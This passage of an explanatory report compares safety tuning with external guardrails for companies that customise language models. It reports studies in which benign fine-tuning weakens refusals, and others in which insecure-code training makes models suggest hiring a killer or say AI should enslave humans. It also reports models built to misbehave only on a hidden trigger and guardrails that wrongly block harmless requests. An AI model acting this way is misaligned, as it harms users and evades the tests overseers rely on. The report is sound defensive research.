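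- β sets how much the drift counts against the reward.

The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates what people want. Without it, training could push the model towards strange text that happens to score well. (It can't rescue a badly chosen reward, such as the user ratings in the GPT-4o update.)

Suppose the starting model helps with 60% of requests of some harmful kind and refuses the other 40%. The reward is 1 for refusing and 0 for helping. The quantity above is largest when each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(r/β), which gives these results:

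| β | Chance that the tuned model helps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 35.6% |
| 0.5 | 16.9% |
| 0.25 | 2.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.007% |

Safety tuning changes how likely a model is to give an answer, but doesn't guarantee any single answer. A weaker penalty makes harmful help rarer, but the chance never reaches zero, because multiplying two positive numbers can't give zero. At 2.7%, the model would still help with about 27 in 1,000 harmful requests.

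A customer's fine-tuning usually works like the first step. It changes the same weights to make the customer's example answers more likely, and its training objective has no term for preserving the model's refusals.

### Harmless examples, weaker refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, were among the first to measure how fine-tuning can weaken safety training. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on public datasets that pair ordinary requests with helpful answers. These were Alpaca and Dolly, which contain general instructions, and LLaVA-Instruct, which contains questions about images. Each model went through the data once.

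The researchers then gave the models 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories that the developers' policies prohibit. GPT-4 rated the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers rated 5, the most harmful.

| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
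| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

In all the cases the researchers show, refusals about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than others, so a company that tested only for violent content could miss most of the damage. Larger changes to the weights at each update and smaller batches of examples generally made the damage worse.

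Qi and colleagues suggested that a model's safety training may weaken because the model forgets its earlier tuning, or because training it to be helpful works against training it to refuse.

### Which data does the damage

Later work favours an explanation closer to the second. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight open chat models. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points.

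The kind of training data mattered a lot. For seven of the models, the researchers trained three versions on each of five datasets, using 1,600 examples. They used LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones.

| Training data | Contents | Versions with weaker refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | General instructions | 21 of 21 |
| Dolly | General instructions | 18 of 21 |
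| Code-Alpaca | Programming instructions | 15 of 21 |
| GSM8K | School maths problems | 3 of 21 |
| MedQA | Medical exam questions | 0 of 21 |

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct originally refused to explain how to rob a bank. It listed the steps after training on the Alpaca dataset, but still refused after the same amount of training on maths problems. A shop's past support conversations are probably more like Alpaca than maths problems, since both consist of requests and helpful replies.

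Cao and colleagues looked for what had changed inside the models with a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal numbers to predict whether a request is harmful. They trained it on the original model and applied it unchanged to the tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probe separated harmful from harmless requests about as well in all 138 versions as in the original. But at the last token before the answer, the versions with weaker refusals kept a median of 38% of the original separation, compared with 87% for the others.

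So the models still represented the difference between harmful and harmless requests. A probe can show that this information is present, but not that the model uses it. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) went beyond probing by copying the final layer's internal state from a safe model into its damaged version. This restored 96.9% of the original lead of refusal words over compliance words at the start of the answer.

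Guo and colleagues also found much faster damage when they trained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on just 100 Alpaca examples. The model's rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. This training was aggressive, with five passes through the data and large updates, and the model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 69% to 55%, a drop that a company would probably notice. With LoRA, a lighter method, the unsafe rate was only 2.4% after 100 examples but 44.8% after 5,000, so lighter training delays the problem more than it prevents it.

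### Training on insecure code

Fine-tuning can make models comply with more harmful requests, but it can also make them give malicious answers to people who asked for nothing harmful. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) reported this second effect in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They first released the work in February 2025, and *Nature* published an extended version in January 2026.

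The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. In each one, a user asked for ordinary code and the answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new tasks.

The fine-tuned GPT-4o also behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code. When a user wrote "I've had enough of my husband", it suggested hiring a killer. When asked for philosophical thoughts about AI, it said that AI should enslave humans. Another copy of GPT-4o judged 20% of its answers to eight selected questions to be misaligned, meaning roughly that they were harmful or went against what people want from an assistant. None of the original GPT-4o's answers were judged misaligned. The researchers call the effect emergent misalignment.

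They compared the model with three others to find the cause:

- One trained in almost the same way on secure code.
- One trained to comply with harmful requests.
- One trained on the same insecure code, but with users who explicitly asked for it, for instance to teach a class about security.

None of the three behaved similarly. The last comparison is the most informative because the code was identical and only the request differed. Betley and colleagues infer that the model picks up the apparent intent behind the answers. Secretly giving someone flawed code is what a malicious character would do, so training a model to do it may also make that character's other answers more likely.

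The effect was nearly absent in weaker models, but about half of GPT-4.1's answers were misaligned. Models that had only been pretrained also showed the effect, so safety tuning can't be its only cause.

The models trained on insecure code generally still refused openly harmful requests, so a test of refusals would miss most of their misbehaviour. Betley and colleagues also trained models that misbehaved only when the user's message contained a trigger, such as a particular word, and these models would pass any test that left the trigger out.

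### How common the effect is

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models. They point out that Betley's group had picked its eight questions because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate of misaligned answers was 6%, compared with 20% on those eight.

The study used 240 new prompts and compared training on insecure code with training on secure code. The effect appeared again in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, showed it in both training runs. Both have more than 200 billion weights.

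Small models can still show the effect. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on four kinds of subtly bad answers. Insecure code led to misaligned answers on 4% of general questions, compared with 20% for bad medical advice and about 25% each for bad legal and security advice. Schreiber and Goldstein likewise found that reckless medical advice affected all 12 models they trained on it. Their general prompts included questions about harm and safety, so that result may partly reflect models repeating what they had just learned.

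These experiments don't cover the strongest current models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which outsiders have limited means of testing. In mid-2026, GPT-4.1 was the largest frontier model that the public could fine-tune through OpenAI's service, according to *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026). OpenAI had closed that service on May 7 to organisations that had never used it. The rise from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 is a reason not to assume that greater capability solves the problem.

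### What reduces the damage

Schreiber and Goldstein propose stopping training sooner. They saved copies of the open models during training on insecure code and tested each one. In five of the seven runs that produced emergent misalignment, a copy saved before the misalignment appeared had already learned at least 90% of the task. Customers of a closed service may not get such copies, but they may be able to reduce the size of each update. For GPT-4o, smaller updates removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

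Betley and colleagues are more sceptical of early stopping. In their runs with a different model, performance on the coding task kept improving after misalignment had begun to rise. Stopping early also worked poorly for medical advice, where misalignment appeared before the model had learned the task. A company would have to test its own saved copies of the model to find out whether a good stopping point exists.

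Another remedy is to mix other data into the training. Kaczér and colleagues compared several methods on Qwen2.5-7B. The reductions below are averages over the four kinds of bad answers, with one training run for each.

| Method | Fall in misaligned answers | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Add 5% harmless examples, chosen at random | 87% | More incoherent answers on two of the four datasets |
| Add 5% harmless examples, chosen by a score | 94% | The provider has to score the examples first |
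| Penalise drift from the starting model | 92% | The model couldn't learn arithmetic with redefined symbols |
| Add an "evil" signal inside the model during training, so that the weights compensate | 97% | The model stopped improving at maths in reinforcement learning |

The score favours answers to which a safe model assigns high probability and a deliberately misaligned model assigns low probability. The drift penalty is the KL term used in safety tuning. The arithmetic result shows its drawback, which is that customers who want new behaviour need the model to drift. The penalty did no harm on a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese.

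Kaczér and colleagues wanted customers to still be able to teach a model narrow tasks, including odd ones. The model therefore still gave bad answers to coding questions about as often with the scored examples mixed in (53%) as without them (52%). A company whose own training examples contain insecure code still has to fix them.

Mixing safety examples into the training data did less to prevent the loss of refusals in Qi's experiments. After training on Alpaca alone, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the worst-rated answers to 31.8% of harmful instructions. Adding 250 safety examples lowered this to 21.8%, and adding 500 lowered it to 19.7%. With 1,000 it was 22.1%, still four times the rate before fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues had more success by repairing the model afterwards. Ten safety examples brought the unsafe rate back to 0% after training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after training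 on 5,000. This would be expected if the model still distinguishes harmful requests and has only become less likely to refuse them. A company should also test whether the repaired model refuses more harmless requests, because the unsafe rate doesn't measure that.

Providers can also screen the training data. In documentation from March 2025, Microsoft describes checking customers' examples for content such as hate, self-harm and violence, and rejecting the job if it finds too much. It then tests the tuned model for harmful answers before the customer can use it. The second check is more useful here, because a filter for hate and violence would flag little in Alpaca and probably wouldn't detect a security flaw in code.

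A few bad examples in a large, otherwise sound dataset may not matter much. Betley and colleagues cite a follow-up study in which at least 75% of the examples had to contain insecure code before emergent misalignment appeared.

Changing the pretraining data seems to offer no protection. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models with different pretraining, including one that had seen extra text about well-behaved AI. All four became misaligned after fine-tuning on harmful advice.

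### What a company should test after customising

A developer's safety tests describe the model before a customer changes it, so the results may not apply afterwards. In the experiments by Cao and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 0.7% of harmful requests before fine-tuning. The lightly fine-tuned versions whose refusals weakened complied with between 34% and 59%.

Published medical models vary widely in how often they give unsafe answers. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 1,100 dangerous medical questions about subjects such as overdoses and covert poisoning. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of the questions. UltraMedical, a medical model from the same Llama family, gave unsafe answers to 61.2%, and another medical model from that family did so for 4.8%. Different groups built these models in different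 ways, so the comparison can't show which part of the training caused the difference.

*JMedEthicBench* (2026), which uses conversations in Japanese, found a smaller decline. Medical tuning lowered Qwen3-8B's safety score from 5.60 to 4.50 and Qwen3-32B's from 6.40 to 4.85. But *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that a medical model also called UltraMedical was consistently safer than its untuned counterpart, while several other medical models were less safe than theirs. The two UltraMedical results come from different tests and may also come from different versions of the model. Either way, a good result on one test is weak evidence that a model will be safe in a different use.

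A company that fine-tunes a model should run the same tests before and after. The tests should include several categories of harmful requests, harmless requests that an overly cautious model might refuse, and ordinary questions unrelated to the training data, where emergent misalignment appears. The company has to repeat the tests each time it retrains. Cao and colleagues found that versions trained on the same data from different random starting points could differ by up to 26 percentage points in how often they complied with harmful requests.

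A company should also ask whether it needs to fine-tune at all. Retrieval can give a support bot the current returns policy without changing the model's weights. On OpenAI's self-service platform, new training jobs end in January 2027. A customer that discovers a problem after that won't be able to add ten safety examples and train again, and would have to return to the untuned model or rely on external controls.

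### The case for training

All these experiments altered a model after its developer had finished training it. They provide little evidence that safety tuning fails in an unaltered model, and a company that only writes prompts and supplies documents leaves the tuning intact.

Safety training affects the probability of every token in every answer, so it works without anyone first having to recognise a dangerous request. This is hard to achieve in any other way. A model without safety training would depend entirely on external controls to prevent harmful answers.

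A tuned model can also take account of context. If someone asks a pharmacy's bot how many tablets of a painkiller are dangerous, they might be a parent whose child has just swallowed some, or someone planning to hurt a relative. A filter that looks for words like "dangerous" and "tablets" would treat the two alike. A good model can use the rest of the conversation to send the parent to emergency services at once and withhold details from the person planning harm. Li and colleagues chose their questions partly because they sound too much like real medicine for simple keyword filters. The external guardrails they tested prevented some unsafe answers, but were brittle and often failed to offer safe help instead.

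Finally, training can cover situations that nobody listed. Betley's experiment is some of the best evidence for this. If 6,000 examples of bad code can change a model's answers about marriage, then examples of good conduct can presumably also affect how it handles requests no developer anticipated. A written rule covers only what its wording includes. The PocketOS rule, for example, mentioned git commands but not databases.

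In the best results, GPT-5.3 gave unsafe answers to only about two of the 1,100 medical questions (0.2%) and scored 99.7 out of 100 for offering safe help, though GPT-5 judged the answers and may have favoured a related model. The newer GPT-5.5 gave unsafe answers to about 45 (4.1%), so a company that relied on the training alone would have had to notice the increase when it upgraded.

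## Guardrail systems and how they differ from safety tuning

A guardrail works outside the model, so a company can keep it when switching models and can change it without retraining the model. Some guardrail products are single filters, while others, such as NVIDIA's open-source library NeMo Guardrails, are frameworks that run checks at several points in a conversation.

### One request to a bank's chatbot

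Suppose a bank builds its support chatbot with NeMo Guardrails. A customer who has logged in writes, "You charged card 4000 1234 5678 9010 a €35 overdraft fee on Tuesday. Can I have it back?" NVIDIA calls each check a "rail", and NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* describes five kinds. With all five in use, the request might go like this:

1. Input: Before the model receives the message, the software replaces the card number with a placeholder. Other input checks look for abuse or subjects the bank doesn't want to discuss. According to NVIDIA's *Guardrails Process*, an input check can also reject a message outright, which stops all further processing.
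2. Dialogue: The software sorts the message into a standard form, such as "ask for a fee refund". The bank has written a script for that kind of request, which requires the bot to look up the fee before it does anything else.
3. Retrieval: A search of the bank's documents returns the current fee policy and an internal note that names another customer. The retrieval check removes the note.
4. Execution: The model requests a refund but writes €350 instead of €35. The execution check compares the amount with the fee on the account and refuses. The model tries again with the right amount, and the refund goes through.
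5. Output: The model drafts the reply "I've refunded the €35, and we won't charge you this fee again." The refund tool's result supports the first half, but no document supports the promise, so a grounding check holds the reply.

NVIDIA notes that input and output checks are the most common guardrails. A bank that used only those two might have missed the €350 refund, because the customer's message was harmless and the bot's reply could have correctly stated the amount it refunded, even though that amount was wrong.

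The framework provides places for these checks, but the bank still has to choose or write them, and some are more dependable than others. The comparison of amounts is ordinary code, so it gives the same result every time. The sample settings in NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration* include a step called "self check facts", which uses a language model to check the draft and can make mistakes. The sample also checks for names, email addresses and card numbers in the customer's message, but only for names and email addresses in the reply. A bank that copied it would have to add card numbers to the reply check.

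Each check that calls a model also takes time. NVIDIA lets companies run several input checks at once, and do the same with output checks. Three checks of 200 milliseconds each would then take about 200 milliseconds instead of 600. But the output checks still can't start until the model has produced some output.

### How a classifier applies a written policy

Many input and output checks send the text to a classifier. One of the best known is Llama Guard 4, a language model with 12 billion parameters that Meta released in April 2025. It is tuned to label text as safe or unsafe instead of replying to it.

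*SEALGuard* (Shan and Yang, 2025) describes the kind of input such a classifier receives. It starts with an instruction to check the user's messages for unsafe content. The list of unsafe categories comes next, then the conversation, each between start and end markers. A final instruction tells the classifier to start its answer with "safe" or "unsafe". If someone asks how to make a bomb, Llama Guard 4 writes "unsafe" and then "S9", the code for indiscriminate weapons.

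The software can also turn the verdict into a score. Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, a page about the previous version, explains that the probability of the first token serves as the "unsafe" score. A message that scores 30% would get through at a bank that blocks everything above 50%, but not at one with a 20% threshold. A lower threshold stops more harmful messages, but also more harmless ones.

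Llama Guard 4 has 14 categories, and NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b* reproduces Meta's definitions. Some suit a bank, such as privacy and non-violent crimes, which include fraud and money laundering. Category S6 covers specialised financial advice, so the classifier could flag a bank's bot for advising a customer on whether to fix their mortgage rate. The bank can leave S6 out of the list, but it would then have no check on bad financial advice. No category covers a false promise about overdraft fees, which the classifier would probably label "safe".

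Meta also warns that some categories depend on current facts. For example, the classifier can't reliably detect defamation without information on whether a statement about a person is false.

A company can run the classifier on the customer's message, the model's reply or both. Checking the message stops a harmful request before the model processes it. Checking only the reply lets the model handle a bad request well, for instance by directing someone in distress to a helpline. In some of Meta's internal tests, checking messages prevented more violations than checking replies, but it also led to more refusals.

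### How Amazon turns a policy into logic

Bedrock Guardrails, a product from Amazon's cloud service AWS, includes Automated Reasoning checks. The software converts a company's own rules into formal logic, then tests a bot's answer against them.

The company uploads a document, such as a lending manual. The software extracts variables and if-then rules from it, and a member of staff reviews them. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives this rule as an example:

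```
(=> (> loanAmount 500000) requiresCosigner)
```

It means that if the loan is greater than 500,000, the borrower needs a co-signer. When the bot drafts an answer, language models translate the question and the answer into values for these variables. A program called a solver then works out whether the rules prove the answer, contradict it or leave it open. With only this one rule, the results would be:

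| Customer's question | Bot's answer | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do I need a co-signer to borrow 600,000? | No | Invalid | The rule contradicts the answer. |
| Do I need a co-signer to borrow 600,000? | Yes | Valid | The rule proves the answer. |
| Do I need a co-signer? | No | Satisfiable | The answer depends on the amount. |
| Do I need a co-signer to borrow 400,000? | No | Satisfiable | The rule covers only loans above 500,000. |

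The last result may be surprising. Logically, the rule doesn't determine whether smaller loans need a co-signer, though most people would take it to mean that they don't. The bank has to add a second rule for loans of 500,000 or less before the software can approve that answer.

AWS says the solver's step is mathematically sound, so its result is right if the translation is right, but language models do the translation and can get it wrong. AWS has several models translate the same text and measures how many agree. If four out of five agreed, the confidence would be 0.8, and a company that required 0.9 would get the result "translation ambiguous" instead of a verdict. Good descriptions of the variables help the models translate correctly. In AWS's example, an employee says they have worked somewhere for two years, but the rule counts months, so the description should tell the models to convert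 years into months.

A "valid" result also covers only the parts of an answer that the software could translate. Suppose the bot writes, "Yes, you need a co-signer, and we'll waive the arrangement fee." If the bank's rules have no variable for the fee, the solver marks the first claim valid without testing the second. AWS lists the untranslated text in its results and advises customers to treat it as a warning.

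AWS announced the product's general release in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) and reported "up to 99% accuracy" at detecting correct responses. This is the company's own best-case figure, and it doesn't show how often the checks approve a wrong answer. In June 2026 AWS added tools that help customers improve their rules. The announcement, *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026), acknowledges that results depend on how well the customer has defined the policy.

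This kind of check suits clear, written conditions. Air Canada, for instance, doesn't accept bereavement requests from customers who have already travelled. That rule would have been easy to encode, and the chatbot's answer to Jake Moffatt would have contradicted it. A rule such as "be considerate to grieving customers" is much harder to express in true-or-false variables and numbers.

### Why most blocks can be mistakes

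Even an accurate guardrail can block more good conversations than bad ones, because there are usually far more good ones.

Suppose the bank's chatbot has 100,000 conversations a month and 0.5% of them, or 500, are bad. The guardrail catches 90% of the bad ones and wrongly blocks 2% of the good ones. It therefore stops 450 bad conversations, misses 50, and blocks 1,990 of the 99,500 good ones. Only about 18% of the 2,440 conversations it blocks are bad.

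In general, if a share *b* of conversations are bad, and the guardrail catches a share *c* of those and wrongly blocks a share *f* of the rest, the share of blocks that are right is

b·c / (b·c + (1 − b)·f)

The table changes one number at a time.

| Situation | Bad conversations stopped | Good conversations blocked | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 450 | 1,990 | 18% |
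| The guardrail catches 99% of bad conversations | 495 | 1,990 | 20% |
| The guardrail wrongly blocks only 0.5% of good ones | 450 | 498 | 47% |
| 5% of conversations are bad | 4,500 | 1,900 | 70% |

When bad conversations are rare, reducing false positives raises the share of blocks that are correct much more than catching the last few bad conversations does. Whether the bank should care more about the 50 it misses or the 1,990 it wrongly blocks depends on what happens after a block. If an employee takes over and spends three minutes on each case, the 2,440 blocks take 122 hours of staff time a month. If the customer is refused and has no other way to ask, the damage may be greater but harder to see.

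The bank also has to check whether a vendor's false positive rate is per conversation or per message. If the guardrail wrongly blocks 2% of harmless messages and the errors are independent, about 18% of harmless ten-message conversations will contain at least one wrongful block (1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18).

### What a second guardrail adds

The bank might add a second guardrail with the same accuracy. The benefit depends on whether the two make the same mistakes, and on whether the bank blocks a conversation when either one flags it or only when both do.

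| Setup | Bad stopped | Bad missed | Good blocked | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One guardrail | 450 | 50 | 1,990 | 18% |
| Two with independent errors, block if either flags | 495 | 5 | 3,940 | 11% |
| Two with independent errors, block if both flag | 405 | 95 | 40 | 91% |
| Two with identical errors, either rule | 450 | 50 | 1,990 | 18% |

If the two guardrails make independent errors, the second misses only 10% of the 50 bad conversations that the first missed, so blocking a conversation when either one flags it lets only 5 through. But this also nearly doubles the number of good conversations blocked. Blocking only when both flag a conversation stops fewer good conversations but misses more bad ones. If the two make identical errors, the bank pays for a second guardrail without any benefit.

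Real guardrails probably fall somewhere in between. Two classifiers trained on the same public datasets may well miss the same kinds of text, or react to the same alarming words. The bank can measure this overlap by running both on past conversations that staff have labelled. If each misses 10% of 500 bad conversations and their errors are independent, both should miss about 5. If both miss 30, the second guardrail adds much less than the table suggests.

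Different types of checks are more likely to make different errors. A classifier might pass a polite message that leads to a €350 refund, but a check that compares the refund with the account would still stop it.

### What tests have measured

Few guardrails do as well in public tests as the one in the bank example. In Meta's own test on English text, Llama Guard 4 caught 69% of harmful replies and wrongly flagged 11% of harmless ones. Across seven other languages, it caught an average of 43% and wrongly flagged 3%. At the English rates, the bank's guardrail would stop 345 bad conversations and block 10,945 good ones, so only 3% of its blocks would be correct. The bank's real false positive rate would probably be lower, since most questions about overdraft fees look nothing like the borderline texts in a safety test.

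Independent tests have found large differences between models. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, gave the same 1,400 or so items from seven public benchmarks to several models and asked each one whether to flag them. About half of the items were harmful. These are some of the results for general-purpose models used as guardrails:

| Model | Harmless items wrongly flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|
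| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.7% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 9.7% | 19.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% |

Gemma-2-9B and GPT-4.1 mini have similar overall accuracy, at 83% and 85%, but if 0.5% of the bank's conversations were bad, Gemma would stop 87 more bad conversations than GPT-4.1 mini and block about 21,400 more good ones. Gemma is the better choice only if a missed bad conversation does the bank at least 246 times as much harm as a wrongful block. That might be true if the bank missed a threat of suicide, but it clearly wouldn't be for a rude message.

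Hu also tested four classifiers built for this job. All four raised fewer false alarms than the general-purpose models did on average, but Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and Google's ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four kinds of harm, so many of the items it missed were outside that policy.

Sending uncertain cases to a person helps some models more than others. When Hu set aside the half of the decisions each model was least confident about, Gemma's error rate on the rest fell from 17.3% to 8.4%, while OLMo's fell only from about 32% to 25%. No bank could afford to have people review half of its conversations, so the gain in practice would be smaller.

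Other tests confirm that guardrails can mistake a sensitive subject for a harmful purpose. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) reports that one classifier, not trained for the task, wrongly flagged 85 of 238 legitimate questions about law and compliance (35.7%). It gives the example of someone asking whether posting radical slogans is a crime under a specific article of the law. A bank's customers ask similar questions, such as what counts as money laundering or what to do after a scam. *Omni-UBench* (2026), which tests guardrails on text, images, audio and video, also found them too sensitive to superficial wording. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 guard models and found that those good at detecting unsafe content often misclassified safe content.

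Guardrails can also be less effective outside English. Shan and Yang found that Llama Guard stopped 59% of unsafe requests in English but 50% with Southeast Asian languages included. OpenAI's moderation tool fell from 60% to 29%. A guardrail they trained for these languages stopped 97%, though on a benchmark they built themselves.

Small differences between published guardrail scores mean little, because the benchmarks contain labelling errors. For *Protect*, Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro review the labels on 48,218 texts from public and private datasets, and its labels differed from the originals for 20.9% of them. Nearly all of these were texts originally labelled as violations that Gemini labelled acceptable. Gemini can also be wrong, and the researchers work for a company that sells guardrails, but a disagreement rate this high makes a two-point lead on a benchmark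 hard to interpret. A bank would learn more by testing guardrails on a few hundred of its own conversations.

Guard models vary even more in delay than in accuracy. Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, cite measurements from 4 to 1,430 milliseconds per turn. *COGNIT-Guard* mentions a typical target of less than 50 milliseconds. Guards that write out their reasoning first are much slower, and *AdaGuard* (2026) reports delays of 7.45 and 11.55 seconds. Few customers would wait that long for an answer about a fee, but the delay might be acceptable before a large transfer.

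Small classifiers are faster and can do well on text similar to their training data. Islam and Surdeanu's largest guardrail, which has 304 million weights, had an F1 score of 87.5 on the test set that matched its training data, compared with 86.8 for a guardrail with 8 billion weights. F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100. But on a set of real chatbot conversations from another source, the smaller guardrail's score fell to 70.0.

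### Tuning and guardrails compared

| | Safety tuning | Guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The model's weights | The software around the model |
| Who decides the policy | Mainly the model's developer | The company, or the vendor whose categories it adopts |
| Speed of revision | Slow, because it takes new training and new tests | Fast for a rule or threshold, slower for a trained classifier |
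| Coverage | Every answer, including situations nobody listed | Only the risks somebody described, at the points where the company placed a check |
| Evidence for auditors | Test results for the model as a whole | A record of each decision, sometimes with the rule behind it |
| Cost | High before release, with no extra step for each answer | Extra computing and delay for each check |
| Typical failure | The model complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one | The guardrail passes harm outside its policy or blocks a harmless message |

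Ramnauth and colleagues describe a trade-off between breadth and strength. Tuning affects everything a model writes, but only by making some answers more or less probable. A check in ordinary code can enforce a limit every time, but only a precisely defined one, such as a maximum refund. A classifier like Llama Guard shares some weaknesses with both, because it covers a fixed list of harms and still gives only a probability.

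Being able to revise a guardrail quickly matters most when the company's own rules change. If the bank abolishes overdraft fees, it can update its guardrail the same day, but it can't ask the model's developer to retrain the model for one bank's fees. Islam and Surdeanu also point out that acceptable content depends on a region's laws and an organisation's policies, which a single tuned model can't reflect for every customer.

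Guardrails can provide more evidence for their decisions than safety tuning can, but how much depends on the guardrail. When Amazon's checks return a valid result, they include the rules that prove the answer, which an auditor can read. Llama Guard gives only a category code. Islam and Surdeanu's guardrail marks the words that led to its decision, so a reviewer could see that it had blocked "How do I kill a direct debit?" because of the word "kill". Tuning can't provide a comparable record because the reasons for an answer are spread over billions of weights.

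Developers often use guardrails and safety tuning together. Claude Fable 5.2 comes with safety classifiers as well as the tuning in its weights. Khatri and colleagues mention Constitutional Classifiers++, an Anthropic system that detects harmful content from the model's internal activations, using about a fortieth of the computation that separate classifiers need. A bank that rents a model therefore often gets both kinds of protection from the developer. But the developer chose them to prevent harms such as weapons development, and they won't stop a false statement about the bank's fees.

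### Objections to guardrails

Critics object that guardrails rely on fixed categories that real harm doesn't always fit. ShieldGemma's results support this, as does Llama Guard's lack of a category for the false promise. Newer guardrails address part of the problem by reading a company's own policy each time they run. *CourtGuard* (2026) describes one that can switch to a new policy without retraining. It averaged 87% accuracy across several benchmarks, about 10 points higher than Llama Guard 4. The 4-billion-weight model in *AdaGuard* scored 88.2 on policies supplied at run time, close to the 88.8 of a general model more than six times its size.

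Somebody still has to write the policy for these guardrails, and the guardrails can misapply it. If they check each message separately, they may also miss harm that develops over a whole conversation. For example, the bank's bot might encourage a worried customer to borrow slightly more in each of ten replies. Each reply might be acceptable on its own, but together they pressure the customer to take on debt. Ramnauth and colleagues propose a second model, called an observer, that follows the conversation over time and can have the first model rewrite or redirect a reply. They have used it in home therapy for autism and in schools. They don't claim an absolute guarantee, because the observer estimates how the conversation is going and can be wrong.

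Khatri and colleagues raise a different objection, that an external guardrail examines only text and misses what happens inside the model. They trained a small probe on the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B to predict whether a request was harmful. On one benchmark, its F1 score was 83.5, compared with 77.3 for Llama Guard 3, which is more than 600 times larger. The probe ran alongside the model in under a millisecond. Its accuracy fits the earlier finding that fine-tuned models still distinguish harmful requests after they stop refusing them.

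The probe is a good addition for a developer or a company that runs an open model. A bank that rents a model can't use one, because the vendor doesn't give it access to the model's internal numbers. Khatri and colleagues tested only one model and left out requests written to disguise their purpose. The probe detects general harm, so it wouldn't detect a wrong fee. To catch that kind of error, the bank needs to check the bot's text, because that is what the customer will rely on.

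The most practical objection to guardrails is that they can make a company feel safer than it is. In *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*, Burt, Maietta and Posniewski argue that guardrails catch obvious problems but miss the contextual ones that usually create legal liability. A bot can give misleading financial guidance or treat a protected group unfairly without using a forbidden word. They recommend that legal teams ask which risks the guardrails don't cover, what evidence shows that they work, and what happens when they fail.

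Burt and colleagues work for Luminos.AI, which sells tools for managing AI risk, so they have an interest in persuading companies that guardrails aren't enough. They also define guardrails narrowly, mostly as keyword filters and toxicity detectors, though Amazon's logic checks and the bank's refund limit can catch mistakes that contain no suspicious words. But their questions are good, and the arithmetic above supports them. A dashboard that shows 2,440 blocks in a month may look like proof of protection, even though about 1,990 of the blocks are mistakes and the 50 bad conversations that got through don't appear on it.

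People who try to get around guardrails sometimes succeed, which is another reason to combine guardrails with limits on what a model is permitted to do.

### Microsoft's two approaches

In autumn 2026 Microsoft publicly pursued both training and outside controls. On September 14, its AI division released a draft code of conduct for the models it develops. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the 37-page document is meant to guide development from 2027. Mustafa Suleyman, the division's head, called it a constitution of sorts for future models in an interview reported in Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). Under the code, models should put human control above finishing a task, and should fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts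 AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

Less than a month later, Microsoft's chief executive argued in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* that companies shouldn't depend on a model's good behaviour (Nadella, 2026). He compares a model to an employee with access to important systems, who might make a mistake or come under someone else's control. Companies already handle that risk by limiting what each employee can access and logging what they do. Nadella wants them to "surround non-deterministic models with strong, deterministic system design" in the same way, and adds that a model provider's assurances don't relieve a company of responsibility.

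Nadella accepts that models can be useful for testing one another, but warns that using one model to monitor another can create "nested black boxes". The controls over what a model can access and do should therefore be outside the model. In the bank example, the refund limit meets this standard, but the "self check facts" step doesn't because it relies on a model's judgement.

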